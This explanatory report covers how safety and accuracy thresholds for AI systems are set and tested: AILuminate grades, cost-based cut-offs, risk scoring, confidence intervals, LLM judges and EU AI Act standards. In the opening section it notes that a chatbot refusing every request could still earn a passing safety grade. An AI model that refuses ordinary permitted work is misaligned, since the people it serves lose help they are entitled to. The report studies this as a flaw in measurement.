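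As of June 2026, MLCommons listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, with public results in English and French. In its FAQ, however, MLCommons calls the release that includes French v1.1. A Chinese version was still in development. A draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, measures how much less safe a model becomes when someone tries to defeat its safeguards with text alone or text and images. MLCommons doesn't name the models in the jailbreak results.

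In the English results on MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 9b got a grade of Very Good, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got a Good. These models all date from 2024, so their grades are of little use for judging current ones. On another results page, MLCommons gives Gemma 2 9b only a Good and lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers prohibited testing or asked for their results to be left out. Letting companies opt out in this way makes the comparison less useful.

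MLCommons warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. A chatbot that refused every request could pass. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice could also pass, because the evaluator checks such advice for a disclaimer, not for accuracy.

### Comparison with the people or system replaced

Many people would accept an AI system if it made fewer mistakes than whoever does the job now. French railway engineers have long used a similar principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Comparing a system with its actual alternative avoids rejecting an imperfect system in favour of something worse.

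The word "overall" causes trouble, however. Suppose the housing office checks its caseworkers' decisions on the same 1,000 applications that it used to test its two AI systems:

| | Errors, first-language applicants (800) | Errors, second-language applicants (200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 32 (4%) | 28 (14%) | 60 |
| System A | 40 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 50 |
| System B | 2 (0.25%) | 48 (24%) | 50 |

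Both systems make fewer total errors than the caseworkers. But System B makes 20 more errors than they do among second-language applicants, who were already doing badly. System A makes eight more among first-language applicants, so both systems would fail a rule that no group may be worse off. Most people would probably still prefer System A to the caseworkers. That is a reasonable view, but it means some applicants face a slightly higher risk so that others face a much lower one, and whether that is fair can't be settled by counting errors.

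A human baseline also requires someone to measure human errors, which few organisations do carefully. Equal error rates don't guarantee equal harm, because a caseworker who misunderstands a rule affects only their own files, while software repeats the mistake in every office that uses it. If the software makes decisions cheaper, the office may also make many more of them. The old practice may also have been unlawful or bad, in which case software could improve on it and still be unacceptable.

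### Weighing costs and benefits

A system that gives probabilities needs a cut-off above which it flags a case, and decision theory supplies a formula for setting it. Let p be the probability that an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, C_FP the loss from a false alarm and C_FN the loss from a missed case. Correct decisions add no loss.

Flagging the X-ray is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving it unflagged costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

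(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the system should flag when

p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off for flagging a patient is a risk of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of a collapsed lung, flagging everyone causes 90 false alarms on average, and flagging no one misses ten cases. Ten missed cases do as much harm as 90 false alarms, so at 10% risk the two choices are equally harmful.

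The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how a given cut-off weighs missed cases against false alarms. Many classifiers use a cut-off of 50% by default, which is right only if the two errors are equally harmful. A hospital that keeps this default when screening for collapsed lungs is in effect treating a missed case as no worse than an unnecessary check on a healthy lung.

The same error weights can show whether a system is worth using at all. The X-ray software described earlier missed 10 of 50 collapsed lungs and raised 95 false alarms among 1,000 images. If one missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, its errors total 10 × 9 + 95 = 185, compared with 450 for flagging nobody and 950 for flagging everybody. Ignoring the price of the software, it beats both alternatives as long as a missed case is between about 2.4 and 85.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Hospital staff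 who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it lies in that range.

This is the most explicit of the four methods, and it gives weight to benefits. It needs well-calibrated probabilities, because a cut-off of 10% means little if only 3% of the cases the system rates at 10% are real. The more fundamental difficulty is deciding whose losses to count.

Suppose a housing office wants software to refuse applicants who are probably ineligible. Paying an ineligible applicant costs the office €2,000, and refusing an eligible one costs it €500 to handle the appeal. The office would minimise its expected costs by refusing anyone whose probability of being ineligible is above 500/(500 + 2,000), or 20%. It would therefore refuse a family with a 79% chance of being entitled to help. Now suppose a wrongful refusal also costs the family €17,500, because they lose their home. The total cost of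 a wrongful refusal is then €18,000, and the cut-off becomes 18,000/(18,000 + 2,000), or 90%. Counting the family's loss raises the cut-off from 20% to 90%, even though the software and its accuracy are unchanged.

### How the context changes the threshold

The ISO/IEC technical report *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (TR 42106, 2026) addresses the context in which a system is used. It contrasts a company that estimates people's disposable income to target advertisements with a bank that estimates it to decide on housing loans. The two uses need different target values because an error that would waste an advertisement for the company could deprive a bank customer of a home.

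The report examines whether existing frameworks can supply such values, using three cases. In a 2024 draft, ISO/IEC placed each case in one of five risk classes from the German Data Ethics Commission, where Class 1 means little or no potential for harm and Class 5 means forbidden:

| System | Main concerns | Likely class | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends training courses to about 120,000 employees | Bias, and stress from unsuitable recommendations | 1 or 2 | Precision or F1 score for each group |
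| Works out what customers want from a chatbot | Ambiguous questions and mixed languages | 1 or 2 | Average number of prompts needed to recover from a misunderstanding |
| Generates clinical pathways, which schedule patients' care | Bias within and between hospitals | 4 or 5 | Satisfaction with treatment, compared across hospitals |

According to the draft, the available guidance is necessary but not sufficient in all three cases. The risk class determines duties, such as audits or continuous monitoring, but neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, sets a numerical target. The possible measures in the table are the draft's own illustrations, and they have no pass marks either.

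The third case also shows how imprecise a risk class can be. The hospital's software is rated "4 or 5". A Class 4 system may operate under strict supervision, while regulators must take a Class 5 system off the market, so the hospital can't tell from this rating whether it may keep using the software. Satisfaction would also be a weak measure here, because patients may not know that a biased schedule delayed their treatment.

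ISO/IEC's proposed remedy is "levels of specification", which would list the tests a system needs at each level of potential harm. The idea is sensible but undeveloped. In the 2024 draft, only five of the 64 cells in the sample table for low-risk systems contained a standard. ISO/IEC also concedes that the boundaries between levels may be arbitrary, because harm falls on a continuous range.

Context matters within a single system too. In the final draft, from December 2025, ISO/IEC points out that averaging a driverless car's detection score over types of object can exaggerate how suitable the car is, because missing a pedestrian is far more serious than missing a street sign. ISO/IEC also notes that common accuracy measures in healthcare assume that clinicians have time to act on every warning. If a ward can check only 20 patients a day, the useful measure is how many of the top 20 warnings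 are right, and the cost formula's 10% cut-off may produce more warnings than staff can check.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that general standards define methods and the evidence developers must keep, while a profile for each sector adds metrics, operating conditions and thresholds. A profile for clinical decision support, for instance, would follow existing practice in health technology assessment. This seems more promising than one set of thresholds for all sectors, because people who know what a missed diagnosis does to a patient would help set the clinical thresholds.

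### CORTEX and the multiplication of ratings

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, try to put context into a formula. They sorted more than 1,200 AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and rated each group's likelihood (L) from 0 to 5 and its impact (I) from 1 to 5. They multiply the two ratings, divide by the maximum of 25 and apply a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I/25)

Then they add five adjustments, each between 0 and 1:

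score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C is the sensitivity of the context, G the level of oversight, T the technical exposure, E the reach of the deployment and R the risk that remains after safeguards. Context is often described as multiplying a risk, but in CORTEX it is added. The default values give each type of system a fixed starting score:

| System | Score if likelihood is 0 | Highest possible score |
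|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | 0.358 (Low) | 0.690 (Moderate) |
| General-purpose assistant | 0.438 (Low) | 0.770 (High) |
| Diagnostic assistant in healthcare | 0.563 (Moderate) | 0.895 (Critical) |

With the context adjustments, discriminatory outcomes, which have the highest ratings for both likelihood and impact, rightly count as High for a general assistant and Critical for a diagnostic one. But adding the adjustments to the risk score produces odd results at the extremes. A hazard with zero likelihood still counts as a Moderate risk in healthcare, and no hazard in a general assistant can be Critical, however likely and severe it is. Multiplying the score by a context factor instead would give a hazard with zero likelihood a score of zero.

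The oversight adjustment is even odder, because submitting to external audits can raise an organisation's risk score. An organisation whose AI management is open to such audits gets a higher value for G than one that only documents its processes.

Likelihood and impact are the only parts that CORTEX multiplies, and this step is unsound. The ratings are ordinal, which means that they show order but not distance. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose the ratings stand for these values:

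| Rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | €1,000 |
| 3 | 1% | €10,000 |
| 4 | 10% | €100,000 |
| 5 | 50% | €10 million |

A hazard with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 has a product of 12 and an expected loss of €1,000. A hazard with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5 has a product of 10 but an expected loss of €10,000. The products therefore rank the hazard with the smaller expected loss higher, and the curve can't correct this because it preserves their order.

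The ranking of the hazards also depends on which numbers someone chose to label the ratings, so it doesn't measure risk. If the highest impact rating were 10 instead of 5, the ratings would still be in the same order, but the second hazard's product would be 20 and it would rank first.

Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings orders two hazards correctly when one is rated at least as high as the other on both, because any sensible scale would give the same order. It is also valid if the numbers are real probabilities and losses. If each step on both scales means "ten times more", adding the ratings is correct instead. A rough grid can therefore separate the worst hazards from the trivial ones, but it can't be trusted for those in between, where a threshold usually lies.

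CORTEX also wrongly assigns a likelihood of 0 to some vulnerabilities that have already led to incidents. Muhammad and colleagues base likelihood on how often each vulnerability appears in a public database of incidents. Overtrust caused by a system's interface has two recorded incidents and abuse of feedback loops has three, yet both get a 0. Incident counts also don't account for how much each product is used, so a rare failure in a popular product can look more likely than a frequent failure in an obscure one.

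In its final draft of TR 42106, ISO/IEC raises two different objections to risk grids. It argues that the grids imply accepting severe harms if they are unlikely enough, and that analysts' estimates "inevitably understate" risk because people underestimate rare events. The first objection applies to any method based on expected harm, including the cost formula. The second is overstated, since people also overestimate rare events that are vivid or recently in the news.

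### Who may be exposed to what

Studying which risks people already accept can inform the remaining judgement but can't replace it, because the level of risk that a society puts up with doesn't show whether it is fair to impose that risk on people who object to it. In a 1969 analysis of accident statistics and economic data, the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. This suggests that a meal-planning app, which anyone can delete, could have a looser threshold than a housing system that applicants can't avoid.

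Measurement can still show that a threshold is too loose or too strict. The housing office's limit of a 10% error rate in either group seems too loose if System A achieves 5% in both. A limit of 0.1% would be pointless if neither the caseworkers nor any available system could meet it. Between those figures, the office has to decide how many wrong decisions applicants may face in return for faster and cheaper service. It should not decide this alone, because the applicants are the ones harmed by the errors. It could at least publish the limit, the number of decisions it covers each year and the losses it counted, so that a tenants' group could dispute the €500 assigned to a wrongful refusal.

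## How certain it is that a system meets a threshold

The housing office's 10% limit applies to every application its software will handle, but the office can test only a sample. System A got 10 of 200 second-language applications wrong, an error rate of 5%. A different 200 might have produced 6 errors, or 15. To account for this variation between samples, testers calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. All of it is below 10%, so the office can be fairly confident that System A meets the limit. If the test had included only 100 such applications, with 5 errors, the error rate would still be 5%, but the interval would extend to 11.3% and the office couldn't rule out a breach.

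### Six violations in 12,000 prompts

Measuring rare failures requires much larger tests. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in six of its answers to AILuminate's 12,000 prompts. Its violation rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit for the top grade. But the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0.018% to 0.109%, so the test has not shown that the chatbot meets the limit. With five violations, the whole interval would have been below the limit.

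The verdict also depends on the type of interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A tester who only wants to know whether the rate is too high can put the whole 5% at the upper end, which lowers the upper bound to 0.099%, and the chatbot passes. Both are 95% intervals, so a standard has to specify which one to use.

A test with no violations can show that the violation rate is very low only if the test is large. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent prompts would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 2,995, so a tester needs about that many prompts without a violation to show, with 95% one-sided confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. Three divided by the limit approximates the number of prompts needed. For aviation's limit of one in a billion, this gives three billion trials.

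These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If a test has 3,000 families of four near-identical prompts, a chatbot that fails one prompt will probably fail others in the same family. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the 12,000 prompts provide only as much information as 12,000 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 4,800 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) was an early argument for reporting this kind of uncertainty in tests of language models. Many test results are still published without it, and an ordinary confidence interval accounts for only some of the ways a test can go wrong.

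### Errors that the interval leaves out

| Source of error | Does an ordinary interval cover it? | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The test happened to include easy or hard prompts | Yes, if the prompts are a random sample | More independent prompts |
| The system answers differently from run to run | Yes, if the test uses the same settings as real use | Repeated runs |
| The judge mislabels answers | No | Human labels and several judges |
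| The test differs from real use | No | More realistic tests and data from actual use |

Testers have to decide which kind of accuracy an interval describes before they calculate it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the second needs a wider interval because it also accounts for chance in which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without clear evidence that they differ on the wider population. Buyers usually care about the wider population because their customers' questions will differ from those in the benchmark.

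Judges can be a larger source of error than the sample. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three language models judge 141 answers to AILuminate practice prompts. Each judge used five versions of its instructions and three temperature settings, and repeated every judgement eight times, for 50,760 judgements in all. The judges broadly agreed on the overall share of safe answers but disagreed about which answers were safe. That disagreement accounted for 43.9% of all the variation, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. (The exact share depends on the statistical model. An alternative model put it at 87%.)

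In this case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the other sources of variation. Adding prompts while keeping one judge can make the problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a value that still contains the judge's error. Messing estimated that using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a result) by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only another 3%.

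*AILuminate* reports an error band that allows for mistakes by its evaluator, and notes that the band for a single result can span several grades. A buyer who sees only the grade "Good" can't tell whether "Fair" was also plausible.

No formula can correct for an unrealistic test. If a model passes 100,000 polite English prompts, the interval around its estimated pass rate is very narrow, but it does not show how the model handles angry customers writing in Polish. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and the United States, repeats NIST's advice to test under realistic conditions.

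### Testing a limit with an imperfect judge

Testers can apply the correction for a judge's two error rates to the limit instead of the result. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this with two sets of answers: a small one that people have labelled and a large one that only the judge has labelled. The small set gives the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate. If a is the limit on the true failure rate, the equivalent limit on the rate the judge reports is

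adjusted limit = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × a

Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The adjusted limit is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25%. The method then subtracts a safety margin to cover chance variation in the judge-labelled set and uncertainty about the judge's two error rates. With 10,000 judge-labelled answers and 1,000 human-labelled ones, of which 40 are harmful, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 8.0% of its answers, equivalent to a true failure rate of about 3.5%.

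About three-quarters of the variance behind that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Having people label more answers would therefore narrow the margin much more than judging another 10,000 answers.

The method becomes impractical for very strict limits. With a limit of 0.1%, the adjusted limit is 5.085%, only 0.085 percentage points above the 5% of answers the judge would flag for a flawless model. Estimating the false-alarm rate that precisely would take more than 170,000 human-labelled harmless answers. It would take far less work to have people check about 3,000 answers directly, or to have them review everything the judge flags and separately estimate how much it misses. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be unreliable for rare failures.

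The paper describes its control of false passes as a guarantee for finite samples, but its theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method kept false passes near the intended 5%. It wrongly rejected fewer good models than human labels alone did when the judge was accurate, but not when the judge was poor.

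### Why a composite needs its own interval

A composite score inherits the uncertainty of its parts. For two components with weights w₁ and w₂, standard errors s₁ and s₂, and correlation r between their errors,

variance = w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2 × w₁ × w₂ × r × s₁ × s₂

The standard error of the composite is the square root of this variance. If each component has a standard error of 0.03 and a weight of one-half, the composite's standard error is 0.021 when the errors are independent and 0.027 when their correlation is 0.6.

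Correlation between measurement errors can change whether a system clearly meets a threshold. If the errors are independent, a combined score of 0.80 has an interval of about 0.758 to 0.842, which is entirely above a threshold of 0.75. At a correlation of 0.6, the interval widens to 0.747 to 0.853 and includes the threshold. Errors often correlate because testers measure accuracy and robustness on the same sample. If that sample contains unusually easy cases, both scores may be too high.

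When two systems are compared, correlation between their scores reduces uncertainty instead, because luck that raises both scores cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The lender's System A beat System B by 0.0125 on a plain average. If both averages had a standard error of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference would be 0.018, so the lead would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

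### The SAFE metrics

The SAFE metrics, developed mainly at the University of Pavia, are a rare attempt to carry uncertainty from individual measurements through to a verdict. *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, by Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, expands the name as sustainability (in practice, robustness), accuracy, fairness and explainability. All four metrics build on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income.

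Babaei and Giudici (2025), in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, explain the accuracy metric, called Rank Graduation Accuracy. Suppose four people borrow money, and the model orders them from lowest to highest predicted risk. The first and third repay, and the second and fourth default. Counting a default as 1, the tester adds up the defaults in three different orders and records the running share of the total:

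| Order | After 1 person | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes, lowest first (Lorenz curve) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True outcomes, highest first (dual curve) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order predicted by the model (concordance curve) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gaps between the dual and concordance curves add up to 1.5, and those between the dual and Lorenz curves add up to 2, so accuracy is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. For yes-or-no outcomes, this equals the share of defaulter–repayer pairs that the model ranks correctly, here three out of four. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a reversed one scores 0. Unlike simple pair counting, the formula also works for quantities such as income.

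The robustness metric applies the same formula to the model's predictions before and after someone disturbs the input data. The explainability metric compares predictions with and without particular input variables. It can show that a loan model depends heavily on income, but not whether a refused applicant would understand the decision, so it measures only part of explainability.

Ranks make the metrics comparable and less sensitive to extreme values, but discard the size of the predictions. A model that predicts risks of 1%, 2% and 3% gets the same score as one that predicts 10%, 20% and 30%, although a lender would charge very different interest rates. In an application to bank employees' pay growth, Babaei and Giudici obtained a rank-based robustness of 0.76. A measure that accounted for the size of the changes gave 0.04. The model would therefore meet a robustness threshold of 0.5 only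 on the rank-based measure.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the SAFE metrics, but it carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse its entries.

### A precise but misleading fairness score

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, measure fairness by how a model's errors are distributed across groups. Each person's error is the distance between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The tester ranks everyone by error and plots each group's cumulative contribution to the total error. These curves end at different heights, so the formula adds to each one evenly until it reaches 1. The fairness score is 1 minus the distance between the curves, divided by a measure of how unequal the errors are overall.

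To test the score, Atif and Giudici simulated 5,000 loan applicants, about 10% of them from a minority group, and trained four models. They then made the predictions for the minority less reliable by adding random noise. In the logistic regression model, the minority's average error rose from 0.052 to 0.110. The fairness score should have fallen, but it rose:

| Model | Score before adding noise (95% interval) | Score after adding noise (95% interval) |
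|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.586 (0.532–0.651) | 0.718 (0.649–0.798) |
| Random forest | 0.585 (0.539–0.641) | 0.698 (0.637–0.768) |
| Gradient boosting | 0.579 (0.528–0.643) | 0.685 (0.623–0.760) |
| Neural network | 0.605 (0.541–0.672) | 0.800 (0.768–0.821) |

The score is misleading because the groups differ in size. A group with a tenth of the people normally contributes about a tenth of the total error. Doubling its errors brings its contribution closer to the majority's, which raises the fairness score. With a minimum fairness score of 0.62, all four unfair versions would pass even if the whole interval had to be above the minimum, and none of the fair versions would. The intervals accurately reflect chance variation, but they can't correct a measure that scores unfair versions higher than fair ones.

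A companion test works better. It shuffles the group labels 2,000 times and checks whether the real groups differ more than the shuffled ones, after correcting for group size. For every model, it found no significant difference before the noise and a significant one afterwards.

The same test, run on 446,902 real mortgage applications from New York State, found statistically significant differences between racial groups for all four models. This is evidence that the errors fall unequally, but not that the differences exceed any particular limit. Even a small difference can be statistically significant in a sample that large, so a regulator would still have to decide how large a difference is tolerable.

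### Confidence regions for credit scoring

Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, add uncertainty to a composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness. It leaves out fairness. The tester first traces how each quality changes under increasing stress, for instance as more input variables disappear, and takes the same number of points from each of the three curves. The compliance score averages every possible combination of one accuracy value a, one explainability value e and one robustness value r:

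compliance score = average of m(a, e, r) over all combinations

Here m is a mean, such as the arithmetic or geometric mean. With 21 points on each curve, there are 21³ = 9,261 combinations.

The researchers use a paired bootstrap to estimate uncertainty. A program draws a new sample from the test cases, in which some cases appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates all three qualities on it. After 2,000 rounds, the results show how much each quality varies and how they vary together. This gives an interval for the composite and a joint confidence region for its parts, shaped like a stretched ball. The region contains the combinations of true values that fit the data, which is useful if each quality has its own minimum.

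In simulations with known true values, the 95% regions contained those values 92.7% to 95.2% of the time, and the paired intervals for the composite did so 94.1% to 97.1% of the time. Resampling each quality separately, as if the errors were independent, gave coverage ranging from 80.2% to 99.8%.

The credit-scoring case uses a well-known German dataset, with 700 loans for training and 300 for testing:

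| Model | Type of mean | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Arithmetic | 0.631 | 0.603–0.661 |
| Logistic regression | Geometric | 0.535 | 0.492–0.567 |
| Random forest | Arithmetic | 0.672 | 0.646–0.700 |
| Random forest | Geometric | 0.601 | 0.567–0.632 |

Assuming independence changed the width of the intervals by about 3% at most, and usually made them slightly too wide. The type of mean mattered far more than correlation. With a threshold of 0.60, logistic regression clearly passes under the arithmetic mean but clearly fails under the geometric mean. Each interval is calculated for one type of mean, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which type to use.

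Uncertainty intervals are even harder to calculate for composites that take the lowest component. Sokolov and colleagues found that when two components are nearly tied for lowest, two standard methods give intervals that differ by about a quarter, and neither is guaranteed to be right. Maximums have the same problem, which matters for NIST's Contextual Robustness Index. NIST plans to carry measurement uncertainty through the index.

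### Two checks on an AI agent

The second application concerns two safety checks on an agent that acts for someone else, for example by making a payment. The first check determines whether the agent may act, and the second verifies afterwards that the action matched the authorisation. Sokolov and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes, 492 of them with faults, and fitted a statistical model for each check.

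The first check scored 0.937 and the second 0.862. Multiplying them gives a combined score of 0.808, with a 95% interval of 0.768 to 0.847. This interval accounts for a correlation of 0.31 between the scores of the two checks, which use overlapping evidence. Assuming independence would have given an interval of 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% narrower. If the whole interval must be above a threshold of 0.77, the system would wrongly pass under the independence assumption.

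In a simpler example, the researchers multiplied the scores of two credit models tested on the same sample. The scores had a correlation of 0.71, so treating them as independent made the interval for their product 23.6% too narrow.

The choice of stress test affected the scores more than any correction for correlation would. Adding random noise to the inputs, instead of swapping high and low values, raised the composite scores for the individual checks by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of their intervals. A vendor who could choose the stress test could therefore more than offset the correction. The case shows how to do the calculation but not how safe any real agent is, because the episodes were simulated, about half of them were faulty, and the scores describe simple statistical models rather than a language model at work.

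Sokolov and colleagues propose attaching a signed certificate to each score, recording the model version, test data, stress test, formula, interval and expiry date. Their example certificate expires after 90 days. A buyer could then see what the interval assumes, which is probably the most useful part of the proposal.

### Pass, test more or restrict use

A tester can make two mistakes: passing a system that breaches the limit, or rejecting one that meets it. The choice of rule decides which is more likely. The table shows the chance that a chatbot passes a test of 12,000 independent prompts with a limit of 0.1%, assuming a perfect judge:

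| Rule | True rate 0.05% (should pass) | True rate 0.12% (should fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass if the measured rate is at or below the limit (12 violations or fewer) | 99% | 32% |
| Pass only if the whole two-sided 95% interval is below it (5 or fewer) | 45% | 0.4% |

The first rule passes almost a third of chatbots whose rate is 20% over the limit. The second rule passes almost none of them, but it also rejects more than half of the chatbots whose rate is only half the limit. The second rule is the better choice when wrongly passing a system could kill someone. If applied to film recommenders, it would mostly keep useful software off the market.

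Sokolov and colleagues use three verdicts instead of two: pass if the whole interval is above the required score, fail if it is all below, and undecided if the interval contains the score. In their agent example, the action is allowed at a threshold of 0.75, but the case goes to further review at 0.80. An undecided verdict reflects the uncertainty better than a forced pass or fail, but someone still has to decide what happens next.

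One option is to test more. With 48,000 prompts instead of 12,000, the chatbot with a true rate of 0.05% would pass the strict rule about 98% of the time. But a developer who keeps adding prompts and stops at the first favourable interval gets repeated chances to pass by luck. The tester should fix the number of prompts in advance, or plan the extra rounds and demand stronger evidence at each one. More prompts also won't help if the doubt comes from the judge or from an unrealistic test, and the extra testing delays a good system for the people who would benefit from it.

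The other option is to restrict use. If the result for X-ray software is undecided, a hospital could let it suggest which images a doctor should read first, while the doctor still reads them all. This limits the harm from a wrong pass but doesn't remove it, because a doctor may look less carefully at images the software ranks last. The restriction also changes how the software is used, so the hospital needs evidence of how well the doctor and software work together. It should record every image the software handles as well as every mistake. Pan and colleagues point out that reports of AI failures rarely include how much the system was used.

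## How regulators, developers, buyers and affected people use the scores

If a test result is inconclusive, a hospital can restrict how it uses the software. The developer decides whether to release the software, a regulator decides whether it may stay on the market, and a patient decides whether to challenge its output. They see different evidence, and a threshold that is too loose harms some of them more than others.

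| Party | Decision | What it usually sees | Who pays if the threshold is too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether a product may be sold | The developer's documents, on request | The public |
| Developer | Whether to release a system, and with what safeguards | Everything, including failed tests | Mostly users and outsiders |
| Buyer | Which system to use, and on what terms | The seller's summary and its own tests | The buyer, but mainly the people it serves |
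| Affected person | Whether to challenge a decision | Often only the decision | That person |

The people with the most at stake generally see the least information about the scores. A threshold that is too strict also harms developers, who lose sales, and patients, who go without a good system.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and AI in products that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices. The housing office's software would probably fall under Annex III, and the hospital's X-ray software under Annex I.

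Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, and then reduce them. The risk that remains, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

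The word "prior" matters because a company that sets its pass mark after seeing the results can always pass. But Article 9 doesn't specify the metric, the threshold, or how confident the provider must be that the system meets the threshold. It also doesn't specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and in practice the provider decides first.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It sets no figures and instead has the Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used to measure it. The seller of System B could truthfully declare an accuracy of 95%. Article 13 also requires results for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", so a buyer might not learn about the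 24% error rate among second-language applicants.

For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a regulator may see the scores only when it requests the documentation after something has gone wrong. This makes the provider's choice of threshold more important than it would be if an inspector checked every product before sale.

These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments that simplify the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 under Annex III and 2 August 2028 under Annex I. The dates were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

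### The European standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but a system that does so gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A provider who doesn't follow the standard has to prove that its system meets those requirements. Most companies will probably prefer the presumption, so whoever writes the standard has a large influence on what "appropriate" accuracy means.

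The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published harmonised standard, with the rest still in development.

That one is EN 18286, on quality management. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft failed its first vote and drew 1,288 comments. The Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, not how many errors its product may make, so the presumption of conformity it gives doesn't extend to the accuracy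 of System B.

Buyers should not confuse EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that many vendors advertise. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two differ fundamentally in their definition of risk and the purpose of the management system.

Of the draft European standards (marked "prEN"), prEN 18228 on risk management is the most relevant to thresholds. The version that CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Providers need one process for judging each remaining risk and another for judging the overall remaining risk. Annexes discuss how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights and what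 counts as objective evidence for them.

The draft also tells providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice, not the latest research. This introduces a comparison with other products, which has the same weakness as AILuminate's reference system. If every benefits system on the market makes twice as many errors for second-language applicants, a provider could present that disparity as the state of the art.

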